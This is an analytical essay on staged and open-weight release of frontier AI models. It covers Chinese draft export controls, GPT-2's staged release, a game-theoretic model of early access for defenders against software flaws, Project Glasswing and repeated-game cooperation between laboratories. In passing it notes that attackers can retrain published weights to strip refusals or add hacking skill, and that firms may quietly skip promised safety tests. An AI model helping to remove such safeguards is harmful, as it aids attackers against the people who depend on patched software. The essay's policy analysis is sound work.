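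The draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model is covered if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had reached the size threshold.

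The rules treat new open releases leniently. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson says companies that open-source their AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, with approval almost as soon as they file. Companies that offer foreign customers a model only through an app or online service would need no export licence. A company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's own systems would need an ordinary export licence.

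| Treatment of the most capable models | Closed service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties for systemic risk | Full duties for systemic risk |
| US testing framework | Voluntary tests before release | Outside the framework |
| Chinese draft export controls | No export licence | Automatic licence |

An automatic licence does not stop a hazardous model, so it is not a safety review. But it would give the government a record of releases and a procedure that it could tighten later. The ministry says safety is one reason for the controls, because AI tools for writing malicious code could help attackers. It also says the controls are not aimed at any particular country, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

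The thresholds give developers some room to avoid the rule. ChinaTalk notes that a laboratory can build a model just below 2 trillion parameters. Because the rule excludes technology that is already public, firms also have a reason to publish before it takes effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm would gain 1 by publishing after three more months of safety work and 0.9 by publishing today. It would normally wait. If the rule would by then require a licence that reduces the gain by 0.2, waiting is worth only 0.8, so the firm publishes today. A truly automatic licence would probably reduce the gain too little to have this effect.

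The export restrictions were still proposals in mid-November, but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies had taken effect on 16 October. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains this distinction in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* and warns companies not to rely yet on the proposed automatic licences. It is unclear how the registration duty applies to open weights. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, a category that may be meant to include open-source releases.

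### The case for exempting open weights

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says any company with servers can host an open model, so hosts compete until prices approach the cost of computing. A costly review could reduce the number of open models. That concern supports a cheap review at least as much as an exemption. The institute itself wants models to pass independent risk evaluations before laboratories publish them.

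A review can also deter research groups whose models pose little danger. Suppose a university's model has a 0.01 chance of being hazardous, and the university would gain 0.2 from publishing it. The model would pass review with probability 0.893, so the expected gain from submitting it is about 0.18. Submitting costs 0.2, so the university keeps the model private. With the earlier illustrative benefits of 12 and damage of 40, outsiders lose an expected 11.6. An exemption for low-risk models would avoid this loss, and it need not cover the most capable ones.

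One argument against reviewing American models is that it achieves little while Chinese developers can publish comparable ones without a review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a policy adviser who says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it relies on voluntary cooperation.

The strength of this argument depends on how similar the models are. When hazards are independent, reviewing only A lowers the chance of a public hazard by 0.15. If a hazard in one model means a 0.75 chance of a hazard in the other, as in the stag hunt, the review lowers the chance by only 0.05, from 0.3125 to 0.2625. If the models are always either both safe or both hazardous, the review achieves nothing, because B's release has already made the hazard public. A bears the same burden in each case. The argument is therefore strong for a model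 that merely matches a public Chinese one and weak for a model well ahead of it.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues more generally that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so a single checkpoint for both would create paperwork without protecting the public equally. These differences are real, but they could also justify a different test for open weights, such as the retraining that OpenAI tried with gpt-oss.

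### The case against

The main objection to the American framework is that its tests cover models that developers can still control after release but exempt open-weight models, which cannot be recalled. A review can prevent an open-weight model's hazards from spreading only before release. Officials can examine the model afterward, but by then they can only help others prepare for its dangers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both kinds of model. Like firm A, Anthropic would benefit commercially if its competitors faced the same requirements, but that does not show his argument is wrong.

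The present exemption may sacrifice less protection than the objection suggests, because a voluntary test with no published pass mark is much weaker than the review in the two-firm example. The exemption would do more harm if the government made the tests binding for closed models only, since some developers could then get around a failed test by publishing the weights.

The US government could also try to reduce domestic use of foreign models. According to Reuters, the administration was considering in November whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. In the two-firm example, such rules would reduce what A loses when B publishes, and perhaps what B gains. But B would still publish as long as it gained anything by doing so, and its model would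 be just as available to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

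## Staged release by a single laboratory

A laboratory can release a model in steps even if no government requires a review. Staging gives defenders time to prepare for the model's dangers. It also gives evaluators time to discover those dangers before the laboratory publishes the weights, which it cannot undo.

Preparation by defenders helps even if the laboratory is certain to publish, but learning about hazards helps only if the laboratory is willing to keep a hazardous model closed. In the earlier illustrative figures, publishing a model immediately is worth 2 to outsiders, the benefits of 12 minus expected damage of 10. If a period of restricted access let defenders prepare well enough to halve the damage, publication would be worth 7. If the period instead revealed half of all hazardous models, and the laboratory kept those closed, staging would be worth 5.5. With both benefits, it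 would be worth 8, before subtracting losses from delay.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim of this staged release as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

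Each stage was irreversible, so the plan depended on learning about larger models from smaller ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Each had roughly twice as many parameters as the one before, and the second doubling raised the score much less than the first. OpenAI treated this smaller gain as a reason to publish the largest version. The inference is reasonable for a skill that improves gradually, but less so for one that might appear only in the largest model.

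OpenAI also learned that misuse was possible when the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was attempting it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are much harder to observe.

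Preparation was less successful. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which it considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August, it had estimated that a practical system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI still published the detector, even though this made detection easier to evade.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release. By then, withholding the last version could have prevented little harm, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that staging worked.

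### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Computer security has an older way of giving defenders a head start, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details later. Anthropic describes the usual deadline as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is available if that happens first.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this deadline as a game. A coordinator acting in the public interest decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software company decides when to release a patch. Immediate disclosure exposes users before a patch exists, but unlimited secrecy gives the company little reason to hurry, so the best deadline lies between the two.

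*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this system to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the company must be able to patch it before attackers find it, and attackers must need some time to turn a patch into an attack. The last condition matters because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users take weeks to install the patch.

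AI models weaken all three conditions by making flaws easier to find and exploit. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* found that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. Disclosure can therefore still be useful when AI makes searching easy, but secrecy gives less of a head start. Landolt and colleagues propose restoring that head start by controlling who gets the model instead of who knows about each flaw.

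### The laboratory's choice of window

*The Oracle's Gambit* uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond. The laboratory commits to a release window of W weeks, and a defender and an attacker then compete over the same software flaws. The window determines which generation of model each side can use.

| Laboratory's policy | Defender's model | Attacker's model |
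|---|---|---|
| Public release (W = 0) | New from the start | New from the start |
| Early access for W weeks | New from the start | Previous until week W, then new |
| Embargo | Previous throughout | Previous throughout |

The defender must detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The patch then reaches 11% of systems per week, so every system has it after nine weeks. The attacker must detect the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. It can instead wait for a patch and work backwards from it. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week, and its AI model determines the probability of success, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds.

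An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. Each attack does damage equal to the share of systems still without the patch. The defender loses what the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

Landolt and colleagues solve the contest by backward induction, starting at the end of the 48-week game. Suppose the attacker has an exploit and the defender has a tested patch. With one week left, the loss is 1 whatever the defender does, because the patch takes a week to start working. With two weeks left, the defender ships the patch at once and loses 1 + 0.89 = 1.89. With three weeks left, it loses 1 + 0.89 + 0.78 = 2.67. If the patch still needs testing at that point, and each test has a 0.37 chance of success, the expected loss is 2.96.

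Working backward to the first week gives the value of every possible situation. The two sides move at the same time, so each week's choice is a small game in which the best strategy may be to choose at random. Because the contest is zero-sum, it has a single value even when several strategies achieve it.

The laboratory then compares every possible window using

laboratory's payoff = defender's welfare - delay cost × weeks withheld.

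The defender's welfare is the negative of the expected damage, minus a small penalty for each step the defender attempts. The number of weeks withheld is W under early access and all 48 under an embargo. The laboratory chooses the policy with the highest payoff.

### Equal access and a defender's lead

If both sides always use the same model, better models barely help the defender. Moving both from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Claude Mythos Preview raises the defender's welfare only from -13.79 to -13.22. Patches arrive sooner, so each attack reaches fewer vulnerable systems, but attacks also start sooner, and their frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

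If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, welfare rises to -9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. The defender benefits from having a more capable model than the attacker, rather than from higher capability on both sides.

The lead follows from the paper's estimated success rates. The next table gives the average time each side would need for a single flaw, assuming the attacker doesn't wait for a patch.

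| Average weeks, calculated from the paper's estimates | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

If both the attacker and the defender have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If only the defender has it, the patch ships a week and a half before the attacker is ready.

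Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer series of steps, but the number of steps is not enough to explain it, because the defender is faster when both sides use GPT-4o. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated success rate for writing exploits rises more than sixfold, while the rates for writing and testing patches roughly triple. If all the rates had risen in the same proportion, the defender would still be faster on average. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on models improving faster at attack than at defence, as well as on the time users take to install patches.

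### The length of the window

For a release of Mythos Preview with two flaws at stake, the best staged-release window is about 24 weeks. It raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with public release. Delay is assumed to reduce the laboratory's payoff by 0.05 per week, or 1.2 in total, which leaves the laboratory with a net gain of 2.28.

A 48-week lead, which the figure of -9.47 appears to describe, would improve welfare by 3.75. The second 24 weeks would therefore add only 0.27 to welfare and 1.2 to the total delay cost. If the delay cost were below about 0.011 per week, 48 weeks would be better than 24.

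In this model, a longer early-access window can only slow the attacker, so the loss from delay is the only important reason to end it. In the disclosure model of Arora and colleagues, a deadline also makes the software company work faster. The defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* needs no such pressure because it bears all the damage. Real software companies often bear only part of the damage, so open-ended early access could let them put off repairs.

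The model also assumes that the laboratory gives the defender's losses full weight. If it bore only 5% of them, like the publisher in an earlier illustration, even a lead lasting all 48 weeks would be worth less than 0.19 to the laboratory, so any window longer than three weeks would leave it worse off than having no window. Landolt and colleagues recognise that a laboratory may choose too short a window, and suggest future work on aligning its incentives with the public's.

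### How reliable the numbers are

Nobody has measured the weekly success rates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from benchmark results and other published evidence while playing five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. To test the results, they drew 150 random sets of success rates for each new model, based on the differences between the five personas' estimates.

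| New model, compared with the previous one | Draws in which early access was best | Median window in weeks | Fall in attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87% | 25 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 | 23% |

Early access was therefore the best policy in 80% to 95% of draws. These percentages are not the probability that early access is actually the best policy. The five personas shared one underlying model and the same evidence, so they may all make the same mistake, and the differences between their answers would not reveal it.

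The draws also used one flaw instead of two, which is why the median window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks rather than 24. Because adding a second flaw doubles the result, it is a poor guide to a world with thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues never use more than three flaws, because the number of situations to calculate grows exponentially with the number of flaws.

The delay cost is also an assumption. There are no public data on what a week's delay costs a laboratory, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window was longer than zero but shorter than the whole game. The finding that some early access is worthwhile is more robust, because it held at every delay cost they examined for Mythos Preview.

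The model's patching speed is based on real data but is probably too fast. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of 63 days to fix a flaw and assume that every system has the patch by then. Because the model's rollout is steady, the average system gets the patch in about half that time. A rollout of about 18 weeks would match the reported average, and it would leave systems exposed for longer under every policy.

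### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something close to the model's early-access policy with Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, but not the public, access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* puts the initial group at about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. In its launch statement, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic predicted that similar capabilities would soon spread to less careful developers.

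The partners identified more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first month, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a new version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software took much longer. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers. By late May, the maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

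| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The May figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and the November figures from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched doubled, but the number of disclosed flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The true backlog may be smaller, since Anthropic doesn't hear about every repair and maintainers have had little time to deal with recent reports.

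These figures are relevant to the game-theoretic model's assumption that the defender uses the new AI model at every step. In practice, Anthropic's model found the flaws, but volunteers with other work often had to check the reports and write the patches. Landolt and colleagues found that the success rates for writing and testing patches affect the defender's welfare more than any others. Helping maintainers might therefore protect users more than extra weeks of early access would.

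Outsiders can't easily judge how well Glasswing worked. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust data it would not release in detail. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access. Such a board would also reassure auditors that they could publish unflattering results without losing their access.

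Anthropic widened Glasswing in June (Davison 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The 24-week window in *The Oracle's Gambit* would have lasted until 22 September. But Fable 5 has safeguards, and Anthropic gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. If the safeguards held, attackers still lacked the full capability after 9 June, so the shorter period does not show that Anthropic released too early by the standard in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

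### What carries over to open weights

The argument for giving defenders a lead also applies to open weights. Defenders need time to write patches and users need time to install them, no matter how attackers eventually get the model. Preparation is also more valuable when a release cannot be undone.

*The Oracle's Gambit* describes general availability, not publication of the weights, and its attacker moves from the previous model to the new one in a single step. A laboratory that plans to publish weights often offers the model through its own service first, with filters and monitoring. If those protections work, attackers gain the full capability only when the laboratory publishes the weights, so the relevant window includes the period of public service. If attackers can easily bypass the protections, the window has already ended, and withholding the weights for longer protects less than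 it seems to. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic offered the public a safeguarded version and kept the full capability for vetted users, but a laboratory can't do this once it has published the weights.

The model also assumes that the weights do not leak. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer had opened a hosted version. With an illustrative 2% chance of a leak each week, a 24-week window would have a 38% chance of ending early and would provide about 19 weeks of protection on average. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that having more partners makes a leak more likely. A laboratory can reduce the risk by hosting the AI model for partners instead of giving them the weights, but evaluators who need to retrain it may then learn less.

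Attackers can also improve an open model after its release by removing its safeguards or training it for hacking. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the attacker's capability stays fixed once the attacker has the new model, and the game ends after 48 weeks. Published weights remain available after that, and some old devices stay in use without ever being patched. Both assumptions make the period after publication look safer than it probably is.

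The paper models staging only as time to prepare, not as a way to learn what the model can do. It assumes that the laboratory knows the model's capabilities from the start and commits to a release date. A laboratory using the window to learn would want to keep the option of extending it, as OpenAI did in August 2019 when it said that new findings could change its plan for the largest GPT-2. The case for a fixed window also depends on defenders being able to repair what the model can attack, so it is much weaker for biological threats, where vaccines are slow to deploy.

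An open-weight developer may lose less from staging than from a simple delay, because it can sell access while it withholds the weights. If the gain of 1 from publishing in the two-firm example accrued evenly over a year, a firm would lose about 0.46 by waiting 24 weeks, provided its rival's behaviour did not change. *The Oracle's Gambit* has only one laboratory, so no rival can end the window early by publishing a comparable model.

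## Whether staged release survives a rival

If a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model, attackers can use those instead, so withholding the laboratory's own weights protects almost nobody. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, but a simple calculation shows roughly how much a rival would shorten their 24-week window.

Suppose, for illustration, that each week there is a 0.05 probability that someone publishes a comparable model. The laboratory is certain to be ahead in the first week, has a 0.95 chance of still being ahead in the next, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

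expected lead = (1 - 0.95²⁴)/0.05,

or about 14 weeks. The chance that a rival arrives before the 24 weeks are over is about 70%.

| Illustrative expected lead, in weeks | 9-week window | 24-week window | 48-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 9 | 24 | 48 |
| Weekly probability of 0.03 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 25.6 |
| Weekly probability of 0.05 | 7.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Weekly probability of 0.10 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

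The risk of a rival release reduces the protection from a long window much more than from a short one. If a rival has a 5% chance of releasing each week, doubling the window from 24 to 48 weeks adds about four weeks of protection on average, and no window gives more than 20. If the laboratory's own weights also had a 2% chance of leaking each week, the 24-week window would give about 12 weeks.

The 24-week window lasts about five and a half months. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch's overall index and by four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests. A four-month lag would end the window about seven weeks early, while a seven-month lag would outlast it. If these lags are average waits, the probability that a rival catches up in any given week is roughly 0.03 to 0.06. A constant probability probably overstates the risk in the first few weeks,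 since a rival needs time to catch up.

The measured lags run from one public release to another, but a release window starts with the first restricted access. Keeping a model from the public also makes it harder for competitors to distil, so a laboratory's lead may last longer than the lags suggest. However, the lags describe the best closed models, and for a laboratory further back, a comparable open model may already be public when its window starts.

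The risk of a rival release doesn't necessarily mean that a laboratory should plan a shorter window. If the laboratory can release as soon as a rival does, then in each week that it is still ahead it weighs one more week of protection against one more week of delay, much as it would without a rival. If it has to stick to an announced date, it also bears the delay cost of the weeks after the rival's release, when holding back no longer protects anyone. Suppose the welfare gain of 3.48 that Landolt and colleagues calculated accrued evenly over the 24 weeks. At their delay cost of 0.05 per week, the laboratory's net gain would be 2.28 without a rival. With the illustrative probability of 0.05 that a rival releases in any given week, it would fall to 1.35 with a flexible date and 0.85 with a fixed one.

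### Playing the two-firm example again and again

In that calculation the rival arrives at random, but a rival can also watch the laboratory and respond with its next model. In a repeated version of the two-firm example, firms A and B play once per model generation. Holding now means keeping to a release schedule both have accepted, and publishing means breaking it by releasing the weights early. The illustrative payoffs are unchanged. Each firm gets 4 if both keep the schedule and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that firm gets 5 and the other gets 1.

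If there were only one generation, both firms would break the schedule. With more to come, each can make its future restraint depend on the other's behaviour. In the simplest such strategy, which game theorists call a grim trigger, a firm keeps the schedule until someone breaks it and never keeps it again. Let d be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to its payoff one generation later. If B uses this strategy, A gets

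4 + 4d + 4d² + … = 4/(1 - d) by keeping the schedule

5 + 2d + 2d² + … = 5 + 2d/(1 - d) by breaking it now.

Keeping the schedule is at least as good when

d ≥ (5 - 4)/(5 - 2) = 1/3.

A firm that breaks the schedule gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later generation, so a moderate concern for future payoffs is enough to keep it on schedule. Both firms need that concern, and the schedule fails if either is too impatient, as a start-up running out of money might be.

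A high discount factor makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to break every release schedule, its best response is to break its own in every generation, however much it cares about the future.

The threat never to cooperate again is also hard to believe, since both firms would gain by agreeing to a new schedule for their next models, even though weights already published stay public. If the firms stopped cooperating for only one generation after a breach, d would have to be at least 1/2. If they stopped for two, it would have to be at least about 0.37.

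Cooperation also fails if the firms know which generation will be the last. Breaking the schedule in that generation puts no future cooperation at risk, so they will break it. They then have no reason to keep to it in the generation before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation.

### An outside publisher

Now suppose a third developer, which has never accepted the schedule, publishes a strong model in every generation. It takes customers from A and B, so each gets 2.5 instead of 4 when both keep the schedule, and a firm that breaks it alone gets 3.5 instead of 5. If both break it, each still gets 2, because an additional free model takes little from firms that already compete with one. The requirement becomes

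d ≥ (3.5 - 2.5)/(3.5 - 2) = 2/3.

A firm still gains 1 by breaking the schedule, but it now loses only 0.5 in each later generation because there is much less cooperation left to lose.

The outsider has this effect because it does the most damage while the firms hold back. If it reduced every payoff by 1.5, including the 2, the requirement would stay at 1/3. If it left the 2 unchanged but made early publication less rewarding, so that a lone breaker got 3, the requirement would be 1/2.

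Firms may also doubt that there will be a next generation to cooperate in, because one of them might gain a decisive lead or run out of capital. If there is a 30% chance in each generation that the race ends, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the next generation a weight of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is more than enough to sustain the schedule without the outsider, but too little with it. With the outsider present, the schedule can hold if that chance is no more than about 26%. A firm that thought it could win the race by publishing early would be even harder to restrain.

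### Breaches that nobody sees

Everyone notices when a firm publishes its weights early, so that breach is easy to punish. A firm can more easily hide that it skipped some of the promised tests or gave favoured customers access ahead of time. Suppose these hidden breaches also gain a firm 1, and its rival discovers each one with probability q. The condition without an outside publisher then becomes

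d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q),

and with one, the 2 becomes 0.5.

| Illustrative discount factor needed | All breaches discovered | Half discovered | A quarter discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside publisher | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Outside publisher | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A firm might also wrongly conclude that its rival has cheated and stop cooperating, which would have the same effect on the schedule as the race ending. A leak could easily look like a breach. If each firm's weights had a 2% chance of leaking in each of 24 weeks, and any leak ended cooperation for good, a discount factor of 0.9 would shrink to about 0.34. This barely meets the requirement without an outsider and falls far short of the requirement with one. Firms that investigate first, or punish for only one generation, would lose less from these mistakes.

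### New publishers

If A and B keep to a staged release schedule, they can attract a new firm that makes the schedule harder to sustain. Suppose the new firm would earn 5 as the only open publisher and 2 if A and B published as well, and entering the market costs 3. It would enter only while A and B kept to their schedule. If A and B are too impatient to keep cooperating after it enters, its entry counts as another way for the race to end. A 20% chance of entry in each generation would then raise the discount factor they need to sustain cooperation before entry from 0.33 to about 0.42.

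Moonshot is a real example of a publisher outside any American release schedule. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that on Moonshot's own benchmarks, Kimi K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5. It suggests that giving the weights away could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure. That benefit doesn't depend on whether the American laboratories cooperate, so a threat to stop cooperating would not deter Moonshot.

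### OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss

OpenAI's first open-weight model in years was due in mid-July 2025. On 11 July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he gave no new date, and the company's research head, Aidan Clark, explained the caution by saying "This one can't be deprecated". Gizmodo notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with nearly a trillion parameters, also on 11 July.

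OpenAI had a new open competitor from the first day of the delay but still waited 25 days, releasing its model on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

The delay is weak evidence that safety work can withstand competition, because OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. Gizmodo reports rumours among developers of a serious technical fault. Willison (2025), listing the Chinese open models that came out that July, wondered whether OpenAI wanted its own to be clearly better. If so, competition lengthened the delay, because a firm that wants a reputation for having the best open model gains little by publishing one that trails. The retraining tests that Wallace and colleagues published in August make the safety explanation credible, but OpenAI could have had all three reasons.

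Kimi K2 also affected the decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues say they gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to the harm a model adds to existing technology, because a developer can do little after an open release. K2, one of the models they compared with gpt-oss, did about as well on a test of practical biological knowledge as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous. K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the outside biology tests, so the baseline changed while the evaluation was under way. A rival can therefore end a delay without putting commercial pressure on the laboratory, by making the laboratory's own model look less harmful in comparison.

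### Mistral Large 4

Mistral planned a staged release for Large 4. On 6 October 2026 it offered the model as a service and promised the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with fewer restrictions and more hacking ability. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 27 October as the date for the weights. They came out on 29 October, still within Mistral's own deadline.

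Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, in the middle of the window, and Mistral did not bring its release forward. Mistral may have felt little pressure to do so. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, it reports a score of 6% for Muse Spark Open and 28% for its own preview.

Waiting also helped Mistral commercially. Stanciuc reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) that further training during the window raised Large 4's score on that test to 41%, just ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at 40%. If Mistral had published the weights on 6 October, Large 4 would have trailed GLM-5.3 by 12 points. Mistral could still offer the model through its own service during the delay, so it probably gave up little by waiting.

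The extra training complicates the safety case because partners who began testing on 6 October had an earlier version than the one Mistral published. Their findings may not hold for the published model, which had become much better at programming. Mistral reports that the published version refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

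The 23-day window was also short by the standard of *The Oracle's Gambit*. At the installation rate Landolt and colleagues assume, a patch released on the first day would have reached little more than a third of systems by 29 October. A longer window might not have protected many more systems if a comparable open model was likely to appear soon anyway.

### Clauses about competitors

Several developers have included a response to rivals in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with a published framework in October 2025 took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

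| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust safeguards if this didn't meaningfully raise overall risk, but would say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security |
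| Meta | A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools |

As in the stag hunt described earlier, even a firm that worries about harm might want such a clause, because its own release adds little harm once a similar model is public.

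Like a grim trigger, a clause of this kind commits a firm to behave well only while others do, and it could help a schedule survive if it deterred competitors. But the threat works only on a competitor that would lose something if the first firm relaxed its safeguards, and it is doubtful that an outside publisher with its own reasons to publish would. If it wouldn't, the clause doesn't prevent the breach and may spread it to other firms.

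A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor can also spread a mistake. Williams and colleagues point out that the company must first establish that the competitor's model has crossed a danger threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies often keep their safeguards confidential, and judging even one's own model takes effort. Suppose, for illustration, that six firms have such clauses and each has an independent 5% chance per generation of wrongly concluding that another has relaxed its safeguards. The chance that at least one firm makes this mistake is about 26%. If that firm then relaxes its own safeguards, the other five can respond to a real breach. With the same payoffs as before, including the outside publisher, this risk alone would reduce a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.66,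 just below the 2/3 needed to sustain the schedule.

Anthropic's clauses have become broader. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. The broader clause in the table dates from October 2024. The policy had also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers, and if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible companies might take the lead. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has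 an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The two-firm example partly supports Anthropic's argument. A firm that keeps the schedule while its rival breaks it gets 1, when it would get 2 by breaking it too. A firm that always kept the schedule would also give its rival no reason to cooperate, since the rival could take 5 in every generation without losing anything. A conditional promise is therefore the better strategy, provided others can tell what would make the firm abandon the schedule and what would make it return. But every firm can make the same argument, and if each expects the others not to cooperate and acts accordingly, they all end up with 2.

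This history is only indirect evidence about open weights, because the policy covers development and deployment in general and Anthropic keeps its strongest models closed. A company that relaxes a safeguard on a closed service in response to a competitor can tighten it again if the competitor improves, but it can't take back published weights.

### Penalties and verification

A binding rule can deter firms from breaking the schedule when the repeated game alone does not. In the case where the schedule failed, with an outside publisher and a weight of 0.63 on the next generation, a firm gains 1 by breaking the schedule and loses future cooperation worth about 0.85 today. A penalty of 0.15 for the first breach would make up the difference. With only a single generation, the penalty would have to be 1, because the firm would have no future cooperation to lose.

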